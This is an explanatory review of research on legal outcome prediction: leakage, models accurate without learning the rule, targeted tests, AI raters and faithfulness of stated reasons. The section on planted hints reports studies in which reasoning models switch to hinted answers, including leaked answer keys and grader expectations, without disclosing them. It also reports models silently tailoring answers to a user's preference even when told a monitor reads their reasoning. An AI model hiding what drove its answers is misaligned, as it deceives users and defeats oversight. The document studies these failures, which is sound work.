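The judge's identity also helps models predict outcomes, although it is not a legal ground. Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair (2026), in *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance*, trained models on 13,937 cases from the same tribunal. A version of Google's Gemma 4 that read only the facts and claims had a macro-F1 of 0.572, and adding the judge's identity to the prompt raised it to 0.601. Their best model, which scored 0.652, processed the judge's identity in a separate component and was also trained on more detailed types of outcome.

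Sójka and colleagues then replaced the judge in each test case with 32 others in turn and left the text unchanged. This changed the probabilities the models gave to the outcomes, and the best model's changed the most. A worker might like to know which judges are more favourable, but a judge could not cite their own identity as a reason for a decision.

The 2.9-point gain from adding the judge to the prompt does not prove that judges treat the same case differently. Some judges may hear more cases of a kind that workers usually lose. The summaries also come from the judges' decisions, so identifying the judge could help a model interpret that judge's wording. Sójka and colleagues trained each Gemma version only once, so part of the gain could be due to chance.

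*Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction* (Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh, 2024) tested more directly whether a model's predictions depended on legal content. The researchers trained a model to predict which articles an applicant to the ECtHR had invoked and which of them the court found violated. Experts had annotated the cases for legal concepts and types of argument. For each concept, the researchers altered the model's internal representation of a case so that a simple classifier could no longer tell whether the concept was present. If the model had relied on these concepts, its predictions should have become clearly worse, but its F1 fell by at most 0.26 points out of 100.

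This is evidence that the model did not reason with those concepts. However, the method removed information about whether a concept came up in a case, and a legal decision also depends on whether the facts satisfied that concept. The model could still have used some information about whether they did.

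## Can a model be right for the wrong reasons when nothing has leaked?

Nobody can write down the complete rule behind a set of real judgments, so it is hard to prove that a model has learned the wrong one. Some researchers therefore invent both the rule and the cases. They write a program that generates fictional facts and applies the rule to them, then train a model on the results. Every label is correct, and no judge drafted the facts in a way that could hint at the decision. If a model scores well on these cases without learning the rule, leakage can't explain its score.

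### A benefit with six conditions

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant has to meet all six conditions:

1. The applicant has reached pension age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The applicant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The applicant is married to the patient.
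4. The applicant is not absent from the UK.
5. The applicant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is less than 50 miles away if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

These conditions depend on 12 facts, since each year's contribution counts as a separate fact. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant numbers to each case to test whether they would cause the model to make errors.

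The training set had 2,400 cases, half of them eligible. The 1,200 ineligible cases fell into six groups of 200, each certain to fail a different condition. The program filled in all the other facts at random. Bench-Capon trained three small neural networks, with one, two and three hidden layers (the layers between input and output). On 2,000 new cases, they scored 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75%.

He then tested how the networks handled age by generating applicants aged 0 to 100 who met every other condition. A network that had learned the rule would have switched from refusing to granting the benefit at pension age. The networks with one and two hidden layers granted it at every age, even to small children. The third network's decisions depended somewhat on age and sex, but its age limits were far too low and were 15 years apart for men and women instead of five. All three networks ignored the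 distance condition.

### Why two missing conditions hardly lowered the score

Most of the ineligible applicants failed several conditions, 4.1 on average, so a network could usually reject them without using their age or the distance.

Bench-Capon worked out how well a network could do with only four of the conditions. He assumed that a condition filled in at random fails half the time. The network rejects the 800 ineligible cases that were certain to fail one of the four conditions it knows. Of the other 400, the first known condition catches 200, the second catches 100 of those left, the third 50 and the fourth 25. That leaves 25 errors. The network also gets all 1,200 eligible cases right, so its accuracy is

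(1,200 + 800 + 375) / 2,400 ≈ 0.99

Bench-Capon gives the figure as 98.95%, which is close to what his networks scored.

The real figure may be even higher, because some conditions fail more than half the time. Steging, Renooij and colleagues, in *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, describe a public version of the data in which capital varies evenly between £0 and £10,000, so only about 30% of random applicants have little enough. Random contribution records meet the second condition in 6 out of 32 combinations. The chance that a random applicant meets all four known conditions is therefore

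6/32 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.014

The network would miss only about six of the 400 doubtful cases and score about 99.8% without using age or distance at all.

Here is an invented applicant who fails only on age:

| Condition | Her facts | Correct rule | Network that ignores age and distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension age | Woman aged 45 | Not met | Ignored |
| Contributions | Paid in all five years | Met | Met |
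| Marriage | Patient is her husband | Met | Met |
| Presence in the UK | Lives in Leeds | Met | Met |
| Capital | £1,000 | Met | Met |
| Distance | In-patient, 20 miles away | Met | Ignored |
| **Result** | | **Refuse** | **Grant** |

The network gets her case wrong, and it would get every case like hers wrong. Of the 2,400 test cases, 200 are certain to fail on age, and each of these has about a 0.007 chance of meeting the other five conditions. The test would therefore contain only one or two applicants like her, and getting them wrong would lower the score by about 0.06 percentage points.

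Bench-Capon suggested that applicants who narrowly fail one or two conditions may be much more common at a real benefits office, because people mostly apply when they have some chance of qualifying. He did not consider this argument conclusive, because it assumes that applicants know roughly what the conditions are. The networks' accuracy fell to between 72% and 77% when he tested them on a mix of eligible cases and ineligible cases that each failed exactly one condition.

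### Testing one condition at a time

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, turned Bench-Capon's check into a general method. Evaluators first measure the model's ordinary accuracy and continue only if it is good enough. Experts then build a targeted test set for each condition of interest, in which the outcome depends on that condition alone, and the evaluators compare the model's answers with the correct ones. The lawyer who tried her program on ten well-chosen cases did much the same thing. Steging and colleagues liken the method to unit testing, where programmers check each part of a program separately.

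In a longer paper with the same main title, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2022) repeated the 1993 experiment with modern software. They generated two kinds of training data. In type A data, as in Bench-Capon's original set, ineligible applicants could fail several conditions. In type B data, they failed exactly one. For each kind, the researchers trained networks on 2,400 cases and on 50,000, and averaged the results over 50 runs. These are the accuracies for networks with one hidden layer:

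| Training data | Type A test | Type B test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, 2,400 cases | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| Type B, 2,400 cases | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Type A, 50,000 cases | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| Type B, 50,000 cases | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

The networks trained on 2,400 type A cases were right 99% of the time on the ordinary test, but on the targeted tests they did no better than giving the same answer every time. Always refusing the benefit would have scored 57.5% on the age test, and always granting or always refusing it would have scored 50% on the distance test.

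Their type B score of 72% suggests that they had not fully learned the other four conditions either. A network that applied those four perfectly and ignored the remaining two would accept all the eligible applicants and reject two-thirds of the ineligible ones, for an accuracy of 83%.

More data of the same kind helped only a little. With 50,000 type A cases, accuracy on the age test rose to 60%, whereas 2,400 type B cases raised it to 86%. The networks needed more cases in which age decided the outcome, and type A data contains hardly any.

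At both sizes, type A training gave the higher score on the ordinary test and the lower score on both targeted tests. Bench-Capon had already seen something similar when he retrained his one-hidden-layer network on single-failure cases. The network still scored 99.25% on the ordinary test. Its age limits for men and women were now the correct five years apart, but both were still 15 years too low.

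The networks could learn the two difficult conditions. When Steging and colleagues tried a simpler benefit with only the age and distance conditions and no irrelevant facts, the networks scored at least 97% on every test, even with type A data. In the full version, the other four conditions already explained almost every refusal, so learning these two would have improved training accuracy very little.

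Learning methods other than neural networks also have this problem. *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law* lists several that researchers had tried on the same benefit. One produced highly accurate explicit rules that left out contributions, while another had trouble with distance. A third also had trouble with contributions until an expert explained why it had got six cases wrong. The same data can therefore support several different rules that are accurate but incomplete.

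The repair requires someone to know already that age matters, because otherwise they couldn't generate applicants who fail only on age. Bench-Capon noted that if the conditions were unknown, nobody could tell which kind of training data they had, or whether the four conditions a network had found were the whole rule.

### Damages under Dutch law

Steging and colleagues next used a real rule from articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch civil code. Under this rule, a person has to pay for damage if they caused it by an unlawful act, the act is imputable to them, and the law they broke was meant to prevent that kind of damage. An act is imputable if it results from the person's fault, or from something they are answerable for by law or common opinion.

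The researchers reduced the rule to ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cases. The person has to pay in 112 of them. Networks trained on 5,000 cases, enough to include all or nearly all of the possible ones, scored at or near 100% on every test. Because a network trained on every possible case could memorise the answers, the researchers also trained networks on 500 cases, which covered about 35% of the possible ones.

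With three hidden layers, these networks scored 98.2% on the ordinary test and 91.5% on the targeted test for imputability. Always answering "pay" would score 87.5% on the targeted test, because the person has to pay in 112 of its 128 cases. Only the other 16 cases, in which the act is not imputable, can show whether a network takes imputability into account. Steging and colleagues report that the network wrongly answered "pay" in 87.5% of those 16 cases.

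That error rate doesn't quite match the paper's accuracy table. An accuracy of 91.5% on 128 cases means about 11 errors, so the network could have got at most about 68% of the 16 cases wrong. On either figure, it usually held people liable for damage that the law did not attribute to them.

The training data again explains why. Of the 912 possible cases in which the person does not have to pay, only 16 fail on imputability alone. Half of the 500 training cases were ones without a duty to pay, so about four of them would have shown the network why imputability matters:

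250 × 16/912 ≈ 4.4

By the same calculation, a network that knew everything except imputability would lose less than one percentage point on the ordinary test.

### When the right facts look important

A developer might try to find the missing condition by using one of two common methods to estimate which facts influence the model. SHAP estimates how much each fact contributed to a prediction, using Shapley values, which Zhang and colleagues also used to measure leakage. LIME makes many small changes to a case and fits a weighted sum that approximates the model's answers to the altered versions.

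In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied both methods to the benefit networks. For the network trained on 2,400 type A cases, SHAP gave a useful warning. Sex and patient type were not among the 20 most influential facts, and distance had about as much influence as the irrelevant numbers.

Networks trained on 50,000 type A cases scored only about 60% on the age test and 64% on the distance test, even though the SHAP results for one such network looked reassuring. Patient type and distance now had a strong influence, and the irrelevant numbers had little. Of the relevant inputs, only sex still ranked low, as expected under the correct rule, since sex matters only for applicants aged 60 to 64. The LIME results that the researchers checked agreed with those from SHAP.

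Importance scores can show that a model's answer depends on distance, but not that the model applies the right limit. A network that approved payment for visits to in-patients up to 80 miles away would also depend heavily on distance. The same problem applies to the comparison between human rights models and an expert. Even if the paragraphs that most influenced a model had been exactly those the expert marked, the model could still have drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

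### From small networks to language models

These experiments show that a model can be highly accurate without learning the rule, even when nothing has leaked, but they can't show how often this happens in practice. The networks were tiny, and the researchers chose how often each condition failed. Real law is also much less tidy. The Dutch experiment treats whether someone broke an unwritten rule of proper conduct as one of ten facts, but in a real case that question might be the whole dispute. However, Bench-Capon got broadly the same results when he repeated his experiment with blurred conditions, so sharp limits alone don't explain them.

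Unlike these networks, language models have already been trained on a great deal of text, including statutes and explanations of them, and could in principle apply a rule stated in the prompt. Steging, Renooij and Verheij tested this with invented puzzles in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025). The prompt told the model to believe witnesses unless there was testimony that they were lying. For example, Alice says the train is late, Bob says Alice is lying, and Charlie says Bob is lying. Nobody accuses Charlie, so his testimony discredits Bob, and Alice should be believed. In a chain like this, the first witness is credible only if the number of witnesses is odd.

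On 2,500 chains of up to 25 witnesses, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 72% of the time. It did much better on chains with an odd number of witnesses than an even number, because it tended to treat the first witness as truthful. Among the even-numbered chains, it reliably solved only those with two witnesses. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, solved all 75 chains it was given, but made mistakes on harder puzzles in which several witnesses accused the first. Newer models have replaced both, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The design is still useful because the program can generate puzzles that are not in any model's training data.

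Another approach is to change the law and keep the facts the same. Han, Yang and colleagues did this in *LawShift* (2025), which covers 31 types of change to a statute. A model that has only learned which facts usually go with which verdict will repeat the old verdict after the law changes. The five leading judgment prediction models they tested showed "significant limitations" in adapting to the new law.

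A good test must also include changes that should make no difference, since otherwise a model that changed its answer after every edit would pass. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested language models with both kinds of change. Replacing intent with negligence can properly change the result of a criminal case, while rewording the facts or changing the defendant's wealth should not. The models often reacted to irrelevant changes and confused similar offences. To address these errors, Chen and colleagues had language models extract the facts and propose statutes, and used a separate logic program to check whether each statute's conditions were met.

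### Passing a targeted test by a shortcut

*PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative of these tests, but it also gives reason for caution about the method. It uses 11,478 pairs of cases built from the Chinese criminal judgments in CAIL2018. Each pair has one case whose facts establish the charge and another in which a language model changed one decisive condition so that the facts no longer establish it, for example by making the defendant too young to be criminally responsible. Two law students independently checked every pair, and a law professor settled their disagreements.

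The researchers then trained two open language models, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B, on about 9,000 of the pairs. Both reached a macro-F1 of about 0.99 on pairs not used in training, which meant they had learned the conditions by the standard of the earlier experiments.

Wang and colleagues also tested the trained models on cases from two other collections, after removing evidence from the facts. Some versions still contained enough evidence to establish the charge, some lacked a decisive fact, and some contained only the accusation. The models answered "established" in 94% to 97% of the cases that lacked sufficient evidence. Their overall accuracy was about 50%, the same as always answering "established".

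Training on the pairs made this problem worse on the larger collection. Before training, Qwen wrongly found the charge established in 63% of the cases with insufficient evidence, and GLM did so in 84%. After training, both did so in 97%.

Wang and colleagues suspect the models learned a shortcut specific to how the pairs were made. In 64% of the pairs, the changed version contains a justification or excuse, such as self-defence or mental illness. A model could therefore do well by looking for facts that favour the defendant and answering "established" when it finds none. That rule works on most of the pairs but fails when the prosecution hasn't shown enough.

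PROSE, the researchers' method, makes a small change to a model's weights meant to correct unsupported guilty verdicts without changing supported ones. It scored lower than ordinary training on the pairs, with a macro-F1 of 0.91 for Qwen and 0.87 for GLM. But on the cases with evidence removed, its accuracy was between 67% and 72%. It still found the charge established in nearly half of the cases without sufficient evidence. These results come from two fairly small models and only 270 original cases. Wang and colleagues also note that their test measures whether the text contains enough facts, which is simpler than a court's standard of proof.

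Researchers can check for simple shortcuts before they use a targeted test. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026), a study of Bangladeshi law, uses 150 new multiple-choice questions, each shown with the section of the statute needed to answer it. Always choosing the longest answer would score 26%, about the same as guessing. This check can rule out a shortcut based on length, but it would not have revealed the one Wang and colleagues suspect, which depends on the content of the cases. They found the problem by testing the models on cases built differently.

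## Do a model's stated reasons show how it reached its answer?

Most of the models discussed so far give only an outcome, and have been criticized for skipping the reasoning. A current language model can also write a page or more on why an applicant should win, citing the facts and earlier cases. But this explanation can be legally sound and still be unrelated to how the model chose its answer, for example when the model has memorized a ruling and then produces plausible arguments for it. An explanation can also accurately describe a bad method. If a model wrote that it chose "violation" because most applicants win, that could tell a lawyer how the model works without providing a legal argument to use in court.

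She therefore needs to know whether the reasons are legally sound and, separately, whether the answer depended on them.

### Marking a model's legal reasoning

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina and colleagues had law students mark legal assessments by GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026 and has since replaced. The cases came from the ECtHR and concerned Article 10 of the Convention, which protects freedom of expression but lets states restrict it for certain purposes. The court works through four steps:

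1. **Interference.** Did the state restrict the applicant's freedom of expression? If not, there is no violation.
2. **Lawfulness.** Did the restriction have a basis in national law? If not, there is a violation.
3. **Legitimate aim.** Did it serve one of the aims that Article 10 lists, such as national security or protecting someone's reputation? If not, there is a violation.
4. **Necessity.** Was it "necessary in a democratic society"? The state must show a pressing social need, give relevant and sufficient reasons, and go no further than its aim requires. If it fails to do so, there is a violation.

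The model received the facts and relevant national law as set out in the judgment, plus a list of the earlier cases the court had cited. A lawyer forecasting a pending case would not have that list. The researchers tried three prompts. The first only described the task, and the second added the four steps, written out by a legal expert. The third had the model work out its own procedure from the court's official guide to Article 10 and then apply it.

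Three senior law students with training in ECtHR law compared the answers with the court's own assessment. They rated how comprehensive each step was from 1 to 5 and gave a missing step 0.

| Prompt | Steps present | Average rating of steps | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 96% | 3.95 | 82% |
| Expert's four steps | 100% | 4.45 | 77% |
| Court's guide | 99% | 4.22 | 77% |
| Always answering "violation" | – | – | 77% |

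The students rated answers on 22 cases, and the court had found a violation in 17 of them. The simplest prompt produced 18 correct predictions and the other two prompts produced 17 each, so the expert's guidance improved the ratings but not the predictions. Across all 60 rated answers, the correlation between rating and correctness was 0.08, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Answers with correct predictions had an average rating of 4.27, and answers with wrong predictions averaged 4.20.

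Raina and colleagues conclude that accuracy is not a good proxy for the quality of legal reasoning. Other evidence supports this, but their study is too small to add much. Even if the 60 answers were independent, the observed correlation of 0.08 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.18 to 0.33. The answers aren't independent, because they concern the same 22 cases, only five of which ended without a violation. Most ratings were also close to the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to compare with accuracy. And the students rated how comprehensive each step was, so a thorough argument for the wrong conclusion could score well.

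The last step of the expert's prompt, as printed in the paper's appendix, is backwards. It tells the model to predict a violation if the restriction was necessary and no violation if it wasn't. If the model received this wording, the prompt was a poor test of whether expert guidance improves predictions.

### A prisoner's printouts

The paper prints the model's full answers for *Tergek v. Türkiye*. In 2018, a Turkish prison withheld two sets of internet printouts that relatives had sent to a man convicted of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation. He said they contained exercises for an injured ankle and material for a course in real-estate management. He received the first set a year later, after a judge found the withholding unlawful, but the prison kept the second.

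With all three prompts, the model predicted a violation, mainly because the prison had refused a whole category of documents without reading these pages. The ECtHR found no violation. It accepted that checking large numbers of printouts could overwhelm prison staff, and that printouts, unlike published books, could be used to get outside messages into the prison. Prisoners also had other ways to obtain reading material.

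Raina and colleagues suggest that the judges applied tacit knowledge the model lacked, namely that a prison needs a workable system. But part of this argument was in the text given to the model. Paragraph 23 described an earlier case in which Turkey's Constitutional Court held that inspecting photocopies in the same way as books would place "an unreasonable burden" on prisons. The ECtHR relied on that paragraph, but none of the model's three answers cites it. All three criticise the Constitutional Court for dismissing the prisoner's complaint with a brief reference to its earlier case law, but don't discuss the content of that case law.

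The model's wrong prediction does not make its legal argument a bad one, since the prisoner's own lawyer could have made the same argument. But the argument leaves out the other side's strongest point, which won the case, so a lawyer who relied on it would have gone to court unprepared to answer that point.

The answer to the expert's prompt was also indecisive about lawfulness. The model had instructions to predict a violation and stop if the restriction had no basis in national law. It wrote that its analysis "strongly supports a finding that the interference was not lawful", but then moved on to the next step. The court had treated lawfulness as settled because the parties did not dispute it, but the model had no access to this information because its input left out their submissions.

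In the last step, the model found the restriction unnecessary and predicted a violation, which is the correct legal inference but the opposite of the published instruction. Either the researchers used different wording from what they published, or the model relied on what it had learned about Article 10 in training. If it relied on its training, the prompt determined the headings of the answer but not the rule the model applied.

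### Can AI raters do the marking?

Expert marking is slow and expensive, so researchers often ask language models to do it. Raina and colleagues gave the same marking task to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models ranked the three prompts in the same order as the students did.

The AI raters matched the students less well on individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of raters and, like kappa, corrects for chance. On comprehensiveness, it was 0.41 among the AI raters and only 0.09 among the students. Each AI rater's correlation with the students' average was between 0.16 and 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the AI raters are consistent with one another but cannot replace human raters.

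The students' alpha of 0.09 understates how closely they agreed, because 87% of their ratings were within a point of each other. Alpha discounts the agreement expected by chance, which is high when nearly every rating is a 4 or a 5.

Still, ratings this noisy limit how closely anyone could match them. If we treat 0.09 as the reliability of one student's ratings, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of three:

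3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23

A rater who always gave the true quality would then correlate at only about √0.23 ≈ 0.48 with the students' average. GPT-5.5, the best of the AI raters, reached 0.33. This calculation is rough, but it means we can't tell from these data whether the AI raters share a bias or the students' scores are mostly noise. The same noise would also hide much of any real link between the quality of the reasoning and whether the prediction was correct.

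Other studies found closer agreement between AI raters and legal experts. In *AppellateGen* (2026), an AI rater's scores for the quality of appeal judgments correlated with those of four legal experts at 0.45 to 0.77 on 50 cases. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) reports that the best of three AI raters agreed with legal experts almost as well as the experts agreed with one another. Its raters scored lists of sentencing factors, which is a narrower task than judging a whole legal argument.

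*BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, gives a reason for caution about AI raters. On average, its AI rater's marks were almost identical to those of blind human reviewers, who differed from one another by about 24 points on the same answer. But when the researchers compared GPT-5.4-mini's marks with a single expert's, it passed their test for replacing a human marker on answers written by people and failed it on answers written by language models. For marks on whether the result was correct, the correlation was 0.76 on human answers and 0.62 on AI answers. This matters because developers most want AI raters to mark AI answers, though the panel of reviewers was small.

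### Hints planted in the question

Even perfect marks from every rater would not show that the stated reasons produced the answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind the prediction. In the Article 10 study, nobody outside OpenAI could check whether GPT-5.4's explanations were faithful. The model generated an average of 1,700 to 3,600 tokens (word pieces) of internal reasoning per case, depending on the prompt, and OpenAI does not release that text. Users get a short summary at most, and with the simplest prompt the summary was empty in half of the cases.

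To measure faithfulness, researchers need cases where they know what influenced the answer. They create them by planting a hint. They ask a question once without the hint and once with it, and keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. Then they check whether its written reasoning discloses the hint:

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning discloses the hint / all switched answers

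Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by adding misleading cues to questions, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

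Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. They answered 498 multiple-choice questions, and each hint pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning disclosed the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relationship to their size. It also depended on the hint:

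| Content of the hint | Disclosed in |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% |

In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the hint in 74.8% of cases, nearly twice the rate in the earlier study. Young's explanations are that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the two studies defined disclosure differently.

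The standard used to judge disclosure can greatly change the measured rate. Young's main figures come from asking Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched for keywords first and used a panel of AI raters only when it found none. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the disclosure rate was 53.9% by the main method and 97.3% by the second. A model can mention the professor and then argue as though that opinion had played no part. Whether this counts as disclosure depends on what the reader needs to know, so a faithfulness rate means little unless the definition is also given.

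Another keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this gap as suppression, but final answers are often short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer, like the students who marked GPT-5.4, would usually not learn about the hint.

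### From planted hints to leaked outcomes

A planted hint is a controlled form of information leakage, in which a researcher can delete the hint and ask the question again. A judgment usually can't be tested this way because there is no neutral version of the same facts to compare it with.

Young's hints also differ from real leakage because they were wrong, so following them lowered the model's accuracy. A leaked outcome is normally right, so using it raises the score and gives readers less reason to suspect the model's explanation. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles with hints. It disclosed 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. The experiment covered one older model and one kind of puzzle, but it suggests that a legal model may not report that it found the outcome in the text.

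Leaked clues are also rarely as obvious as a tag containing the answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested subtler ones on 15 open-weight models, including some of the largest, in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. In one scenario, the question concerned a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also received information about which side the user would favour. This was either a short summary that stated the preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. The information appeared either in the user's message or in a document that a software tool had returned.

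The models' answers followed the preference in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on how the models received it. Gema and colleagues then counted how often the reasoning behind those answers mentioned a decision to tailor them. All 15 models mentioned this decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and less often when the information came from a tool. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning did not reliably make them mention it more often.

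Gema and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-Luna read the transcripts and estimate how much each answer had been tailored to the user. They scored it by how often it ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one, so guessing would score 0.5. GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 0.71 and 0.73, and seeing the answering model's reasoning added at most 0.02 to what it scored from the question and answer alone.

A court's account of the facts is more like the raw emails than like a hint that states the answer. Experiments with explicit hints may therefore overstate how often a legal model's stated reasons would mention the influence of slanted wording. This is an extrapolation, because a user's politics and a court's choice of facts are different kinds of clue. Both 2026 studies also used open-weight models, so their rates may not apply to the closed models that many lawyers use.

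An explanation that mentions a leaked clue is good evidence that the model used it. When the disclosure rate is low, though, the absence of a mention is only weak evidence that the model didn't. Suppose a model relies on a clue in 40 of 100 cases, and its explanations mention the clue in only 10 of those 40. A reader who discards those 10 cases is left with 90, and the model relied on the clue in 30 of them.

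### Changing the law and keeping the facts

Another test is to change the rule a model cites and see whether its verdict changes too. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) gives the example of prison staff who read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. A model should probably find a violation of Article 8 (private life) but not of Article 3 (torture). If it gives the same verdict whichever article it has to apply, the reader can learn little about how it decided from the article it names.

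Sadhu and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, none of them close to the current frontier. The models usually named the right authority, but replacing Article 8 with Article 3 changed the verdict in only 31% to 59% of cases, depending on the model. Merely rewording the question changed it in 14% to 23%. These figures are hard to interpret because the correct answer is often the same under both articles, since a state may have violated both or neither.

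A set of non-disclosure agreements gives a clearer test. The models had to say whether a contract imposed a particular obligation. In 12 cases, the correct answer was "yes" for one of two obligations and "no" for the other, so a model that applied both correctly would always change its answer. The models changed their answers in 50% to 67% of these cases.

Sadhu and colleagues take their results as evidence that verdicts often do not depend on the authority a model names. Ordinary mistakes could explain the contract results equally well. On the full set of contracts, the models were right between 58% and 77% of the time. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on each question and its errors are independent. Its answer changes if it gets both questions right or both wrong, so the expected rate is

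0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

This is in the middle of the observed range. The models may have tried to apply the obligation they named but done it badly. Either way, a lawyer has reason not to treat a correct citation as proof that the model applied the obligation.

Some researchers try to tie a model's answer to its reasons by having it write its argument in formal logic. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) tested this on a similar set of contracts in *Know Your Limits*. Accuracy was highest when a language model worked through the formal argument itself, without a separate logic program to check it, but this gain did not mean the reasoning was faithful. They also found that many legally sound conclusions did not follow strictly from the text without unstated assumptions.

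### Asking a lawyer about what influenced the model

Written explanations often read like good legal reasoning, but it is uncertain whether they reflect how the model reached its answer. Researchers can also find the passages that influenced a model and ask a lawyer whether they are good reasons. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) did this with a LEGAL-BERT-based classifier that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) found a violation but writes no explanation. They first built a new dataset without the inadmissible cases that had distorted the 2019 ECtHR collection. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.77.

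They extracted passages with two techniques. MaRC searches for a small set of passages that preserves the classifier's prediction when it hides everything else. ISR chooses among several ways of scoring words, including LIME, and keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most. Two measures compare the probability, p, that the classifier gives to its predicted outcome with and without the passages:

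sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(passages alone))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without the passages))

MaRC scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, after both measures were adjusted for what the classifier does with a blank text. Randomly chosen passages scored 0.25 and 0.45. ISR scored 0.62 for comprehensiveness but only 0.28 for sufficiency, barely above the random passages.

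A legal expert then read only the extracted passages from ten cases in which the court had found a violation, and judged whether they supported that finding and whether they were enough to establish it. ISR's passages failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven. Many were fragments such as "agreement . 7 . on", from a dispute over a Moscow flat. Another expert, who had picked passages from the same cases by hand, mostly chose whole paragraphs that told a coherent story.

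These results fit earlier studies of ECtHR classifiers. Santosh and colleagues found little overlap between the paragraphs that influenced a model and those an expert had marked. Staliūnaitė and colleagues compared the influential paragraphs with those the court had cited in its ruling and found correlations of at most 0.094.

The extraction techniques may have produced the broken fragments, so the fragments are weaker evidence than they appear. A technique that selects short runs of words can cut a relevant sentence in half even if the classifier used all of it. The passages also did not fully account for the predictions. When the classifier was given only MaRC's passages, its F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.58, not much above the 0.51 it scored with random passages. The expert may therefore have rejected a poor description of what the classifier relied on, and what it actually relied on could be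 better or worse.

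## Does the same problem arise in medical AI?

Researchers often score medical AI the same way as legal AI. For example, *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions* (Turan, Baydemir and colleagues, 2026) judged ChatGPT and Gemini by whether they agreed with doctors about which patients could leave intensive care. But medicine also allows tests that are difficult to run on court judgments. Hospital records show when doctors ordered each test or drug, so researchers can score a model on what it predicted before the doctors acted. They can also remove the X-ray from a question about an X-ray, or follow patients to find out whether the model's advice helped them.

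### Diagnoses recorded after the patient has left

The closest medical counterpart to the facts section of a judgment is the list of diagnosis codes in a hospital record. Staff use these codes for billing and finalise them only after the patient is discharged or dies. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three simple models to predict deaths in hospital from these codes alone, using 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital.

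All three models had an AUROC of about 0.97. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The codes that raised the predicted risk most included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. A doctor who wants an early warning doesn't have this information yet, so this is information leakage in the strict sense. The documentation for the MIMIC database warns researchers about the problem. Ramadan and colleagues found that 37 of 92 published studies had nevertheless used diagnosis codes from a hospital stay to predict an outcome of the same stay. They did not measure how much the codes had raised the studies' scores.

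### A warning that came after the doctors had acted

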